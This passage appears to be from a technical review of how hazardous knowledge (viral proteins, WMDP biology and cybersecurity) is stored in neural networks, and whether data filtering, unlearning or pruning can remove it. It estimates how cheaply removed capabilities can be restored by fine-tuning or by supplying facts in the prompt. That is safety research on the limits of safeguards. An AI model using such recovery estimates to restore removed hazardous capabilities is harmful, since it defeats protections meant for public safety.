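Proteins can be separated more cleanly than text because databases record which organism each one comes from. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the database. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

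Removing viral proteins from the training data barely changed predictions on non-viral proteins but made predictions on viral proteins worse. The harm grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. In one test, models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and are scored by a correlation that reaches 1 for a perfect ranking. From the smallest to the largest size, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the filtered one. About 36% of the improvement therefore came from structure that can also be learned from non-viral proteins, though the statistical uncertainty runs from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

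Rathi and Radford found the same growth with size in language models. Maiwald and colleagues note that Roland and colleagues (2026) also found it, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The remainder therefore depends on the size of the model as well as the domain. A small model may learn only the general patterns that also appear in other data, while a larger one also learns the details.

A small gap is ambiguous for the same reason. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the mutation score by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The small drop for influenza could mean that almost everything the model knows about its proteins is shared, or that the unfiltered model had learned little for the filter to remove. Filtering tended to do the most damage, at least in filling in amino acids, to the families on which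 the unfiltered models had performed best, which supports the second explanation.

Maiwald and colleagues quickly restored the lost ability by fine-tuning the filtered models on the removed proteins. Matching the unfiltered model at filling in amino acids took 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters and 14–24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. The larger range corresponds to 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which costs $47 to $79. At every size, recovery took fewer than 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining. The fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions on non-viral proteins.

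Maiwald and colleagues point out that relearning took a growing share of the pretraining tokens as models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found a falling share. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, so the total against which they measured relearning grew with size. Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and a protein database is much tidier than the web.

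### Small remainders and large ones

If the remainder is small, it needs few parameters, so a developer could confine it to a few units and delete them. However, anyone with the right text could then restore it with little training. A larger remainder takes more training to restore, but it also takes up more of the network, which makes it harder to confine.

Suppose, for illustration, that a subject contains 10,000 facts that text on other subjects doesn't teach, and that a model needs 20 passages of 300 tokens to learn each one. Relearning them all would take 60 million tokens, about a fifth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. With 10 million such facts, it would take 60 billion tokens, more than a tenth of their whole pretraining run. Few attackers could train on that much text, but the developer would have to fit a thousand times as many facts into the part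 of the network set aside for deletion.

The trade-off isn't strict, because relearning also requires the text. A small remainder that exists only in a few unpublished documents could be hard to recover even though relearning it would take almost no computation. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably omit the effort of finding them from their estimate. But a small remainder may not need relearning at all. An attacker who has the missing facts can put them in the prompt, as in the open-book test, and the model can apply its shared skills to them.

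A small remainder doesn't automatically end up in separate units. The range theorem suggests that a domain that never occurs without its neighbour tends to share neurons with it. A large remainder could even be easier to find inside a network, because training on more text about it is more likely to build features for it. The filtering experiments can't settle this, because they compare whole models and don't show where any of them stores its knowledge.

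### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Unlearning gives some indication of what sits next to hazardous knowledge in a finished model. Li and colleagues made the WMDP benchmark partly to test unlearning. It now has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), which describes a newer unlearning method. Ordinary pretrained models already know many of the answers, so experimenters can test unlearning on them directly.

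The first version of Li and colleagues' method compares a layer's activations for prompts that call the model a novice in a hazardous subject with those for prompts that call it an expert. Fine-tuning then shifts the activations on hazardous text in the novice direction, while a penalty holds the activations on Wikipedia text in place. Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity together from two models, with these results (percentage of questions correct, where guessing gives 25%):

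| Test | Zephyr (7 billion parameters): before → after | Yi (34 billion parameters): before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |

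The smaller model kept nearly all of its college biology, but its score fell to the level of guessing on the virology test, which includes introductory material useful to any medical student. In biology, then, the method could separate hazardous knowledge from the subject as a whole but not from virology, the part closest to it. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of benign biology because it overlapped too much with the hazardous questions, so the filtering study offers no comparison on virology.

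The damage may reflect the method more than the network. The penalty protected only Wikipedia text, so nothing in the fine-tuning protected introductory virology. *RippleBench* (2025) examines this with about 353,000 generated questions on topics at increasing distance from the WMDP biology questions. With one unlearning method, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while two others caused steep losses at every distance. If the pattern of damage varies this much between methods, the damage from any one method is poor evidence of which subjects share neurons.

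### A task that cannot be learned on its own

The decomposition treats shared skills and the remainder as amounts that can be added. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied a toy task in which they don't add up, because one can't be learned without the other. The task uses parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in a set are 1, and 0 otherwise.

1. Each input is a string of bits. The first few are control bits, one for each simple task, and the rest are task bits.
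2. Each simple task has its own small set of task bits, which the network has to discover. The sets don't overlap.
3. If one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of that task's bits.
4. If several control bits are on, the correct answer is the parity of all of their tasks' bits taken together.

Suppose one task's bits are 1, 0, 1 and another's are 1, 0, 0. Their parities are 0 and 1. With both control bits on, the network must find the parity of all six bits. Three of them are 1, so the answer is 1, which is also the parity of the two separate answers. A network that has learned the simple tasks can therefore solve the composite one by combining their results.

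The main experiment had four simple tasks, each requiring the parity of four bits hidden among 64 task bits. The composite task required the parity of all 16 relevant bits. Finding these directly is extremely hard, because even a network that uses 15 of the 16 does no better than guessing. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, differing only in their random seed, on a mixture of the simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded, which fits the idea that one layer computes the simple parities and the next combines them.

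If real capabilities worked this way, the hazardous text would teach little without the benign text, and the remainder would be a final step that combines skills the model already has. Filtering could then produce a large gap because the model would never have seen that step, but relearning it might take little training. The remainder would look large by the first measure and small by the second. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in realistic settings. They observe that self-driving cars need no broad corpus of text. Text prediction also differs from parity in that partial knowledge helps.

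They next tested whether skills can be separated inside a network. They trained networks on two groups of tasks that shared no task bits, each made up of three simple tasks and their composite. To isolate one composite, they pruned (permanently removed) neurons, starting with those whose ablation affected it least, and then briefly retrained the network on that composite. Often the other composite could also be partly recovered, so the two were entangled even though they had no inputs in common. Entanglement varied with the random seed, and in some networks, pruning for one composite irrecoverably removed the other.

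Extra training could produce the separation that pretraining had not. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the composite they wanted to keep, adding a penalty on the total size of each neuron's weights that pushes whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune more neurons without losing the wanted task, and the unwanted one did not return at any level of pruning.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. After a moderate amount of retraining on Python, models pruned of the neurons that seemed least important for Python did no better than models pruned at random. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their estimate of importance could find. They used a simple pruning method and did not test what the pruned models could still do outside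 Python.

### Exploit-writing and ordinary programming

An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw in software. To write one, a programmer must understand how programs use memory, how systems communicate and what a piece of code does when it receives unexpected input. Programmers need the same understanding to find and repair bugs. Exploit-writing therefore probably has larger shared skills and a smaller remainder than the biology of dangerous pathogens, where much depends on specific findings. Li and colleagues argue that most cybersecurity knowledge is used for both attack and defence, whereas some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, could be removed with little harm to medicine.

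Their unlearning results offer some support. In the larger model, scores fell by 15 points in college computer science and 6.3 in college biology. In the smaller model, they fell by 3.0 and 0.7 points. But the hazardous cybersecurity text came from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the penalty protected only Wikipedia text, so the method may have damaged the handling of code in general. Each computing test has only about 100 questions, so the smaller model's 3-point fall amounts to about three answers.

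Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text and recovered its score on the hazardous questions. This relearning test might have been more informative, but the first version of their paper describes the text as the benign computing corpus in one place and the hazardous corpus in another. If it was the benign corpus, ordinary computing text was enough to bring the hazardous knowledge back, which would be strong evidence of overlap or of incomplete removal.

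*CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on vulnerabilities in real software, provides a weaker hint. Models may have seen the code and the vulnerability reports in pretraining, and *CyberGym* reports that this had a limited effect on their performance. That fits the view that general skill with code matters more than recall of particular flaws. But the comparison only tests whether having seen a vulnerability helps a model with that same vulnerability, and a model could do well on new ones because it had read a lot about old ones.

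None of the three filtering experiments removed text about software security, so they don't show how much worse a filtered model would be at writing exploits or how much retraining it would need to recover the skill. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* learned to keep hazardous cybersecurity text. Hamidieh and colleagues' estimates of transfer treat all code as one domain, so they don't separate security from other programming. To fill this gap, researchers could train one model on everything and another without security text, then test both on finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. If the second model came close to the first, filtering or deleting security knowledge would offer little protection, because most of the capability would come from programming skills that developers want to keep.

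## Does compute-optimal training leave models short of capacity, and does shortage separate or mix functions?

Pretraining puts pressure on the two resources likely to be scarce in a language model, its parameters and the dimensions of its token vectors. Whether this pressure separates functions or mixes them depends on which resource is scarce and how often the functions need it at the same time.

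### How much text a model gets per parameter

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Compute-optimal training means choosing the combination of model size and amount of text that gives the lowest loss for that computation. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so doubling the parameters halves the amount of text the developer can use.

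Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their methods fits the final loss with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model of the text would have, *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from too little training. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that as the budget grows, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Developers had been putting most of the extra computation into model size. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. With roughly the same computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had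 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

For a compute-optimal model, moving a little of the budget from parameters to training text does not change the loss. This requires α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the loss from too few parameters (*A*/*N*^α) is then about 0.85 times the loss from too little training text (*B*/*D*^β). A compute-optimal model is therefore short of parameters by construction, and nearly as short of them as of text.

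The best number of training tokens per parameter is not always twenty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have confirmed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, but that one of them found a lower ratio of tokens to parameters to be best for higher-quality data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the twenty-token ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately go far beyond it to get small models that are cheap to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B had 2.46 trillion tokens of training text, about 350 per parameter, and that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reportedly had 15 trillion, about 210 per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the same 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

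Extra text lowers only *B*/*D*^β, the part of the loss that comes from too little training, so overtraining makes size the main limit. The smaller Llama 3 model was trained on about 94 times the compute-optimal amount of text for its size. If β is about 0.3, that cuts this part of the loss to roughly a quarter of its compute-optimal value, and the shortage of parameters then causes about three-quarters of the loss that more text or parameters could remove. This is only a rough guide, because it applies the formula well past the 500 billion tokens on which Hoffmann and colleagues tested it.

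A theoretical model by Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, reaches the same conclusion. They derive the rule of equal growth by assuming that the number of concepts a model can learn is proportional to its size. In their model, a network that is small for its compute budget, as overtrained models are, has more than enough text to learn every concept it has room for, while a network that is too large has room for more concepts than it can learn from the text.

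### How many bits a parameter can hold

Several groups have tried to measure model capacity directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences contain no patterns to generalize from, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The number of bits stored is the information in the dataset minus the bits still needed to encode the dataset using the model.

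As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the amount of information a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. The limit was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

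Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and calculated the fewest bits a model would need to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. Their models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. This standard is stricter than recitation because the models could use the facts to answer questions.

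*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data test with its own family of small transformers and gets only about 0.8 bits, so the figure depends considerably on architecture and training. The table applies each estimate to the smaller Llama 3.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 8 billion parameters | Training tokens per bit of capacity |
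|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 29 billion bits | 520 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 16 billion bits | 940 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 8 billion bits | 1,900 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random data | 0.8 | 6 billion bits | 2,300 |

Suppose a very good model of the text needs, on average, one more bit to identify each next token. This is a cautious guess, equivalent to giving the right token a typical probability of one half. The corpus then holds 15 trillion bits, about 520 times the highest estimate of the model's capacity. Chinchilla's corpus would hold 20 bits per parameter, between five and six times its capacity. Gopher's would hold about one bit per parameter, which could in principle fit. By this measure, models became severely short of capacity with the move to longer training.

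However, most of those bits are accidents of wording that a model doesn't need to store, and useful facts take up much less room. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. On this estimate, even a fairly small model has room for common knowledge.

A shortage of capacity would appear in less common knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts useless text, the model's capacity for the biographies fell 20-fold if each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much like a website's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. So labels on the text can lead a model to use more of its capacity for one source, although the experiment doesn't show whether the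 model stores that source's knowledge in particular units.

A shortage of parameters also changes how a model learns. Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text and found that performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces general patterns. This pressure encourages reuse but doesn't determine which neurons hold the shared information.

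### Parameters and neurons are separate limits

Estimates in bits per parameter are a poor guide to how many features must share each neuron, because a developer can change the number of neurons without changing the number of parameters. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) illustrates this by comparing two transformers. The number of parameters is roughly the square of the width (the length of the model's vectors) times the number of layers, so a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers has about as many parameters as one with a width of 8,192 and 8 layers. But counting one neuron for each dimension in each layer, as Katta does, the deeper model has about 131,000 neurons and the wider one about 66,000.

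Earlier scaling experiments found that a model's shape (its depth and width) has little effect on loss if the number of parameters stays fixed. If two models have the same number of parameters and learn the same features, but one is twice as wide, the wider one has to fit twice as many features into each neuron. Katta argues that this is inconsistent with the standard account of superposition, because how rarely a feature occurs depends on the text, not on the model's shape. Either the two models learn different features or the standard account is incomplete. This matters for specialization because models with the same number of parameters can differ in how heavily their neurons are shared.

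### When a network drops, keeps or overlaps a feature

The account that Katta questions comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who studied it in a network small enough to draw. The input *x* is a list of feature strengths, and in the interesting cases most of them are zero. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, *h* = *W*ᵀ*x*, and then reconstructs it as *y* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Row *W_i* of the weight matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. The loss is the average of

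Σ *I_i* (*x_i* − *y_i*)²,

where *I_i* is the importance of feature *i*. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in, the solution depends on how often the features are zero:

| How often each feature is zero | What the trained network does |
|---|---|
| Never | Gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three |
| 80% of the time | Stores the four most important as two pairs of opposites and drops the fifth |
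| 90% of the time | Stores all five, arranged as a pentagon |

To see why in a simplified case, suppose features A and B are each either 0 or 1 and only one dimension is left for them. The network can store A and drop B, or store A as +1 and B as −1 along the same line, with no offset *b*.

1. If only A is present, the stored number is +1. The network reads A correctly, and its reading for B is −1, which ReLU turns into the correct value of 0.
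2. If only B is present, the same thing happens the other way round.
3. If both are present, they cancel to 0 and the network misses both.

Dropping B costs *I_B* every time B occurs. Sharing costs *I_A* + *I_B*, but only when A and B occur together. Sharing is therefore cheaper if

P(A | B) < *I_B* / (*I_A* + *I_B*),

where P(A | B) is the fraction of B's appearances in which A is present too. If the features are equally important, the threshold is one half. If A is four times as important as B, it is one fifth. The frequency of B cancels out of the comparison, so what decides the matter is how often A accompanies it. When features occur independently, P(A | B) is simply the frequency of A, which is why overlap becomes attractive as features become rarer.

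Features can overlap as directions without sharing neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that the token vector has no special axes, since rotating it and adjusting the next weights to match would give an identical model. But each neuron in a feed-forward block applies its own nonlinear function, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Having more features than neurons can outweigh this pressure. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons in their toy networks that responded to a single feature and others that responded to several unrelated ones.

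### Why overlap is cheap in wide models

Five directions in a plane interfere with each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has much more room. The overlap between two random directions, written as vectors of length 1 with *m* coordinates, is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. If we rotate the space so that the first vector becomes (1, 0, …, 0), the dot product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's *m* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/*m* on average.

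Overlaps also add up when many features are active at once. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, they typically shift a feature's reading by √(100/*m*).

| Width *m* | Mean squared overlap | Typical overlap | Typical disturbance from 100 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0020 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

The disturbance is almost half the size of a full-strength feature in the narrower space, but an offset and a ReLU can filter out most of it in the wider one.

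### Are real language models in superposition?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used nearly the same toy network to study how loss depends on width. They gave the network a few common features and a long tail of rare ones, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With positive weight decay, the network represented only the most common features, which they call weak superposition. When they replaced weight decay with a term that pulls each feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features with overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition.

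In the weak case, the loss comes from the features the network drops, so it depends on how quickly their frequencies fall off. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^1.2, the loss should fall roughly as 1/*m*^0.2, so doubling the width *m* cuts it by only 13%. In the strong case, the loss comes mainly from overlaps, and the squared overlaps shrink as 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions, as long as they are not too skewed.

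Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which turns the token vector into a score for each possible next token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. After they subtracted the part of the loss that does not depend on size, the rest fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. They classified all four families as being in strong superposition.

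Some overlap was inevitable, since more than fifty thousand token directions cannot all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions. It is more informative that the models keep directions for the whole vocabulary and spread the overlap about as thinly as random directions would. But tokens are the simplest features a model has, and the final matrix doesn't show how functions are divided among feed-forward neurons. The fit to the loss is even weaker evidence, because other theories also predict a loss inversely proportional to width. Liu and colleagues argue, however, that the one they discuss suits networks with more parameters than they need. They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

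They didn't study why ordinary training leads to strong superposition, but they expect that designs that encourage superposition would lower the loss. Such designs would make features overlap more, which makes it harder to switch off one without affecting others.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this work from width to training time in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. In their toy task, a network must reproduce 1,024 features, each multiplied by its own constant. The features don't interact, so a network with enough dimensions can treat each one separately. Chen and colleagues compared networks that had a dimension for every feature with networks that first compressed the features into fewer dimensions through a fixed random matrix.

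Without superposition, the network learned the features one after another, starting with the most common. After 1,000 units of training time, it had learned about 400 of the 1,024. In one setting, the loss fell so slowly that ten times as much training would lower it by only about a fifth. With superposition, the network learned all its features at similar rates, and the loss in the middle of training fell about tenfold for each tenfold increase in training time.

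The features were completely separate in the task, but the compressed network's weights for them spread over the whole matrix. In the uncompressed network, each diagonal weight belonged to one feature, and deleting it would have removed only that feature. This is direct evidence, though only from a toy model, that a shortage of dimensions can mix functions that would otherwise stay separate. Chen and colleagues fixed the random compression in advance, whereas a language model learns its own and might arrange related features more neatly. The compressed network's speed advantage was also temporary, because it eventually reached a floor that the uncompressed network did not have.

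### Shortage of connections

Béna and Goodman found that a different shortage had the opposite effect. Their network has two modules, each of which sees an image of one handwritten digit. The network must report one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can recognize its own digit alone and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

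Béna and Goodman varied the fraction of possible connections that were present between the modules. The first version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), used modules of 100 neurons, which allow 10,000 connections in each direction. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only when the network had fewer than about 100 of these connections. With more connections, each module also came to carry information about the other's digit. If modules can exchange information easily, training does not favour keeping it in one place.

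The final version, published in 2025, adds two other influences on specialization. When the two digits tended to be equal, the modules did not specialize, since knowing one digit revealed much about the other. When both modules saw both pictures, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing when each module became too small to recognize two digits.

In that result a shortage of neurons led to separation, which complicates the simple contrast in which scarce connections separate functions and scarce neurons mix them. This may be because every example contains two digits, so the network always has to process both. In terms of the condition for sharing, P(A | B) is 1, so functions that share neurons interfere with each other on every example. Similarly, when the features in Elhage and colleagues' network were never zero, the network kept two of them and gave each its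 own dimension. Scarcity of neurons or dimensions seems to favour separation when functions are needed together and overlap when they are needed at different times.

### Which shortage does a transformer have?

A standard transformer lacks the sparse connections that Béna and Goodman imposed. Every neuron in a feed-forward block takes the whole token vector as input and adds its output to the whole vector, and all later layers can use the result. Two groups of neurons that handled different subjects could therefore exchange information without extra connections.

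Attention heads are the closest thing to a limited connection in these models. A head works with a small number of dimensions, 64 in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, while a large model's token vector has thousands. This limits how much a single head can carry, but it doesn't separate any group of neurons from the rest, because training decides which dimensions each head uses and all heads read from and write to the same vector. Mixture-of-experts models do have internal boundaries, but their experts also write to a shared token vector. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in storage.

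A transformer has few parameters for the amount of text it sees, and few dimensions for the number of features it has to represent. Overlap between features also does little harm when the input is text, because a passage uses only a small part of what the model knows. It may require English grammar and some knowledge of tax law, but it leaves most of what the model knows about chemistry, football and Python unused. This differs from a task in which both digits appear every time. Pretraining therefore does make capacity scarce, but mostly in a way that tends to make functions overlap.

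### Which subjects would share with virology?

The condition for sharing predicts, against intuition, that a virology feature is more likely to share a dimension with a feature for church modes than with one for general biology. General biology accompanies virology almost every time, so storing the two features as opposites would cause an error on nearly every virology passage. Medieval music almost never accompanies virology, so those features could share a dimension with hardly any loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. However, nothing in training would give a feature a clean direction because it is safety-critical. In the toy model, a feature's importance is how much its errors add to the loss, which is unrelated to how dangerous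 the knowledge is.

This gives hazardous knowledge a second way to become entangled with other knowledge. Virology can share units with general biology, but it can also share them with unrelated subjects because they rarely appear together. Ablating a "virology neuron" could then damage the model's knowledge of medieval music, and a researcher who tested only college biology and chemistry would miss it. Sharing between unrelated subjects could also explain why two unlearning methods did harm at every distance in the RippleBench test, but so could general damage to the model.

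Removing directions instead of neurons would reduce the accidental damage. Deleting one random direction from a vector of 4,096 dimensions removes, on average, only 1/4,096 of the squared length of any other feature. The loss grows with the number of directions, so deleting a domain that occupied 1,000 of them would remove about a quarter of the squared length of every unrelated feature, assuming the directions are random. If a model fit its virology features into a few dozen dimensions, deleting them would remove only around 1%, but the virology features would overlap heavily with one another.

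## Do large transformers change their internal features during pretraining?

Features have to form before a shortage of dimensions can affect how they share a network. In the lazy regime, features stay close to their random starting state, so any specialization in a unit is slight and due to chance.

### What a lazy network can learn

Let *f*(*x*; *w*) be the network's output for input *x* with weights *w*, and let *w*₀ be the starting weights. If the weights move only a little, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

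*f*(*x*; *w*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *w*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) · (*w* − *w*₀).

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) lists how much the output changes for a small increase in each weight. It depends only on the input and the starting weights, so training changes only the multipliers *w* − *w*₀. The network therefore behaves like a linear model with a fixed list of random features. Training can change how much each feature influences the output, but it can't create new ones.

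Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived a condition that guarantees this behaviour. For the squared-error loss, training is lazy if

κ = ‖*f*(*w*₀) − *y*‖ · ‖*D*²*f*(*w*₀)‖ / ‖*Df*(*w*₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where *y* is the target, *Df* the slope of the output with respect to the weights and *D*²*f* its curvature. In other words, the network can reach the target before its slopes have changed much.

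The smallest two-layer network, *f* = *ab*, shows how the size of the starting weights affects this. In both rows below, training must raise the output by 2.

| Starting *a* and *b* | Starting output | Target | κ | Final *a* and *b* | Output according to the first-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 102 | 0.01 | 10.10 and 10.10 | 101.99 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 100 | 1.42 and 1.42 | 0.27 |

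When the starting weights are large, a 1% change is enough and the formula is nearly exact, but when they are small, the weights grow fourteenfold and the formula fails.

Laziness can prevent a network from solving a task in a general way. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) examines networks that must judge whether two inputs are the same or different. The general solution needs a particular structure in the hidden weights, which a lazy network can't form because those weights barely move. The lazy network relies on statistical associations instead and needs far more training data. Chizat and colleagues also found that standard image networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, so laziness is unlikely to explain the success of such networks.

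### How width and learning rate decide the regime

Language models have token vectors with thousands of dimensions, and some ways of scaling a network make it lazier as it gets wider. Consider a network with *n* hidden neurons whose output is *f* = *c* Σ *v_i h_i*. Here *h_i* is the activation of neuron *i*, *v_i* is its output weight, and *c* is a constant that stops the sum from growing with *n*. The *h_i* and *v_i* start as random numbers of typical size 1. Suppose the input is 1, the output is 1 too low, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η adjusts only the input weights.

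1. Each activation changes by η*cv_i*.
2. The output therefore changes by *c* Σ *v_i* (η*cv_i*) = η*c*² Σ *v_i*², which is about η*c*²*n*.
3. With *c* = 1/√*n* and η = 1, the output changes by about 1, and each activation by about 1/√*n*.
4. With *c* = 1/*n* and η = *n*, the output again changes by about 1, but each activation also changes by about 1.

| Scaling | Change in each activation, width 100 | Change in each activation, width 10,000 | Change in output |
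|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1/√*n*, η = 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| *c* = 1/*n*, η = *n* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks correct the error equally well. The first does so through ten thousand tiny changes that add up, with no single neuron doing anything new, while every neuron in the second changes by as much as its starting value.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) extended this analysis to deeper networks. It considered every way of scaling the initial weights and learning rates by a power of the width. Some choices make the network's values grow without limit, and others stop it from learning. As the width goes to infinity, each remaining choice either lets the features change or makes training lazy, but not both. The default scaling in common software makes training lazy because the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/*n* to keep training stable.

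Their remedy is the maximal-update parametrization, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable. For plain gradient descent at width *n*, the output weights start at a typical size of 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. The learning rate grows with *n* for the input weights, stays constant for the hidden layers and shrinks as 1/*n* for the output weights. The rules differ for AdamW, the optimizer most language model developers use, where doubling the width halves the learning rate of the hidden layers.

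Yang and Hu also proved that pretrained features in the lazy limit are no better than random ones, so pretraining is useless if developers then replace the output layer, as they often do when they adapt a model to a new task. They tested this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from large amounts of text. The lazy limit gave essentially random vectors for American cities and states, whereas the feature-learning limit separated the two groups. Pretrained language models do adapt well to new tasks, which is good indirect evidence that their features change.

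The theorem describes infinitely wide, fully connected networks that train for a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't imply that a large model with default scaling is lazy. Under the 1/√*n* rule, increasing the width from 1,024 to 16,384 cuts the change in each activation only fourfold, and developers train larger models on more text. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also disputes the claim that features don't change in the lazy regime, partly because small changes in many neurons can add up. Even if this is right, it offers little support for specialization, which requires large changes in particular neurons.

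### Deep models and lazy blocks

A similar problem arises with depth. A transformer consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to the token vector *h*. To keep the sum under control in a network with *L* layers, developers can multiply each block's output *F* by a factor that shrinks with depth:

*h*_(ℓ+1) = *h*_ℓ + *L*^−α *F*(*h*_ℓ).

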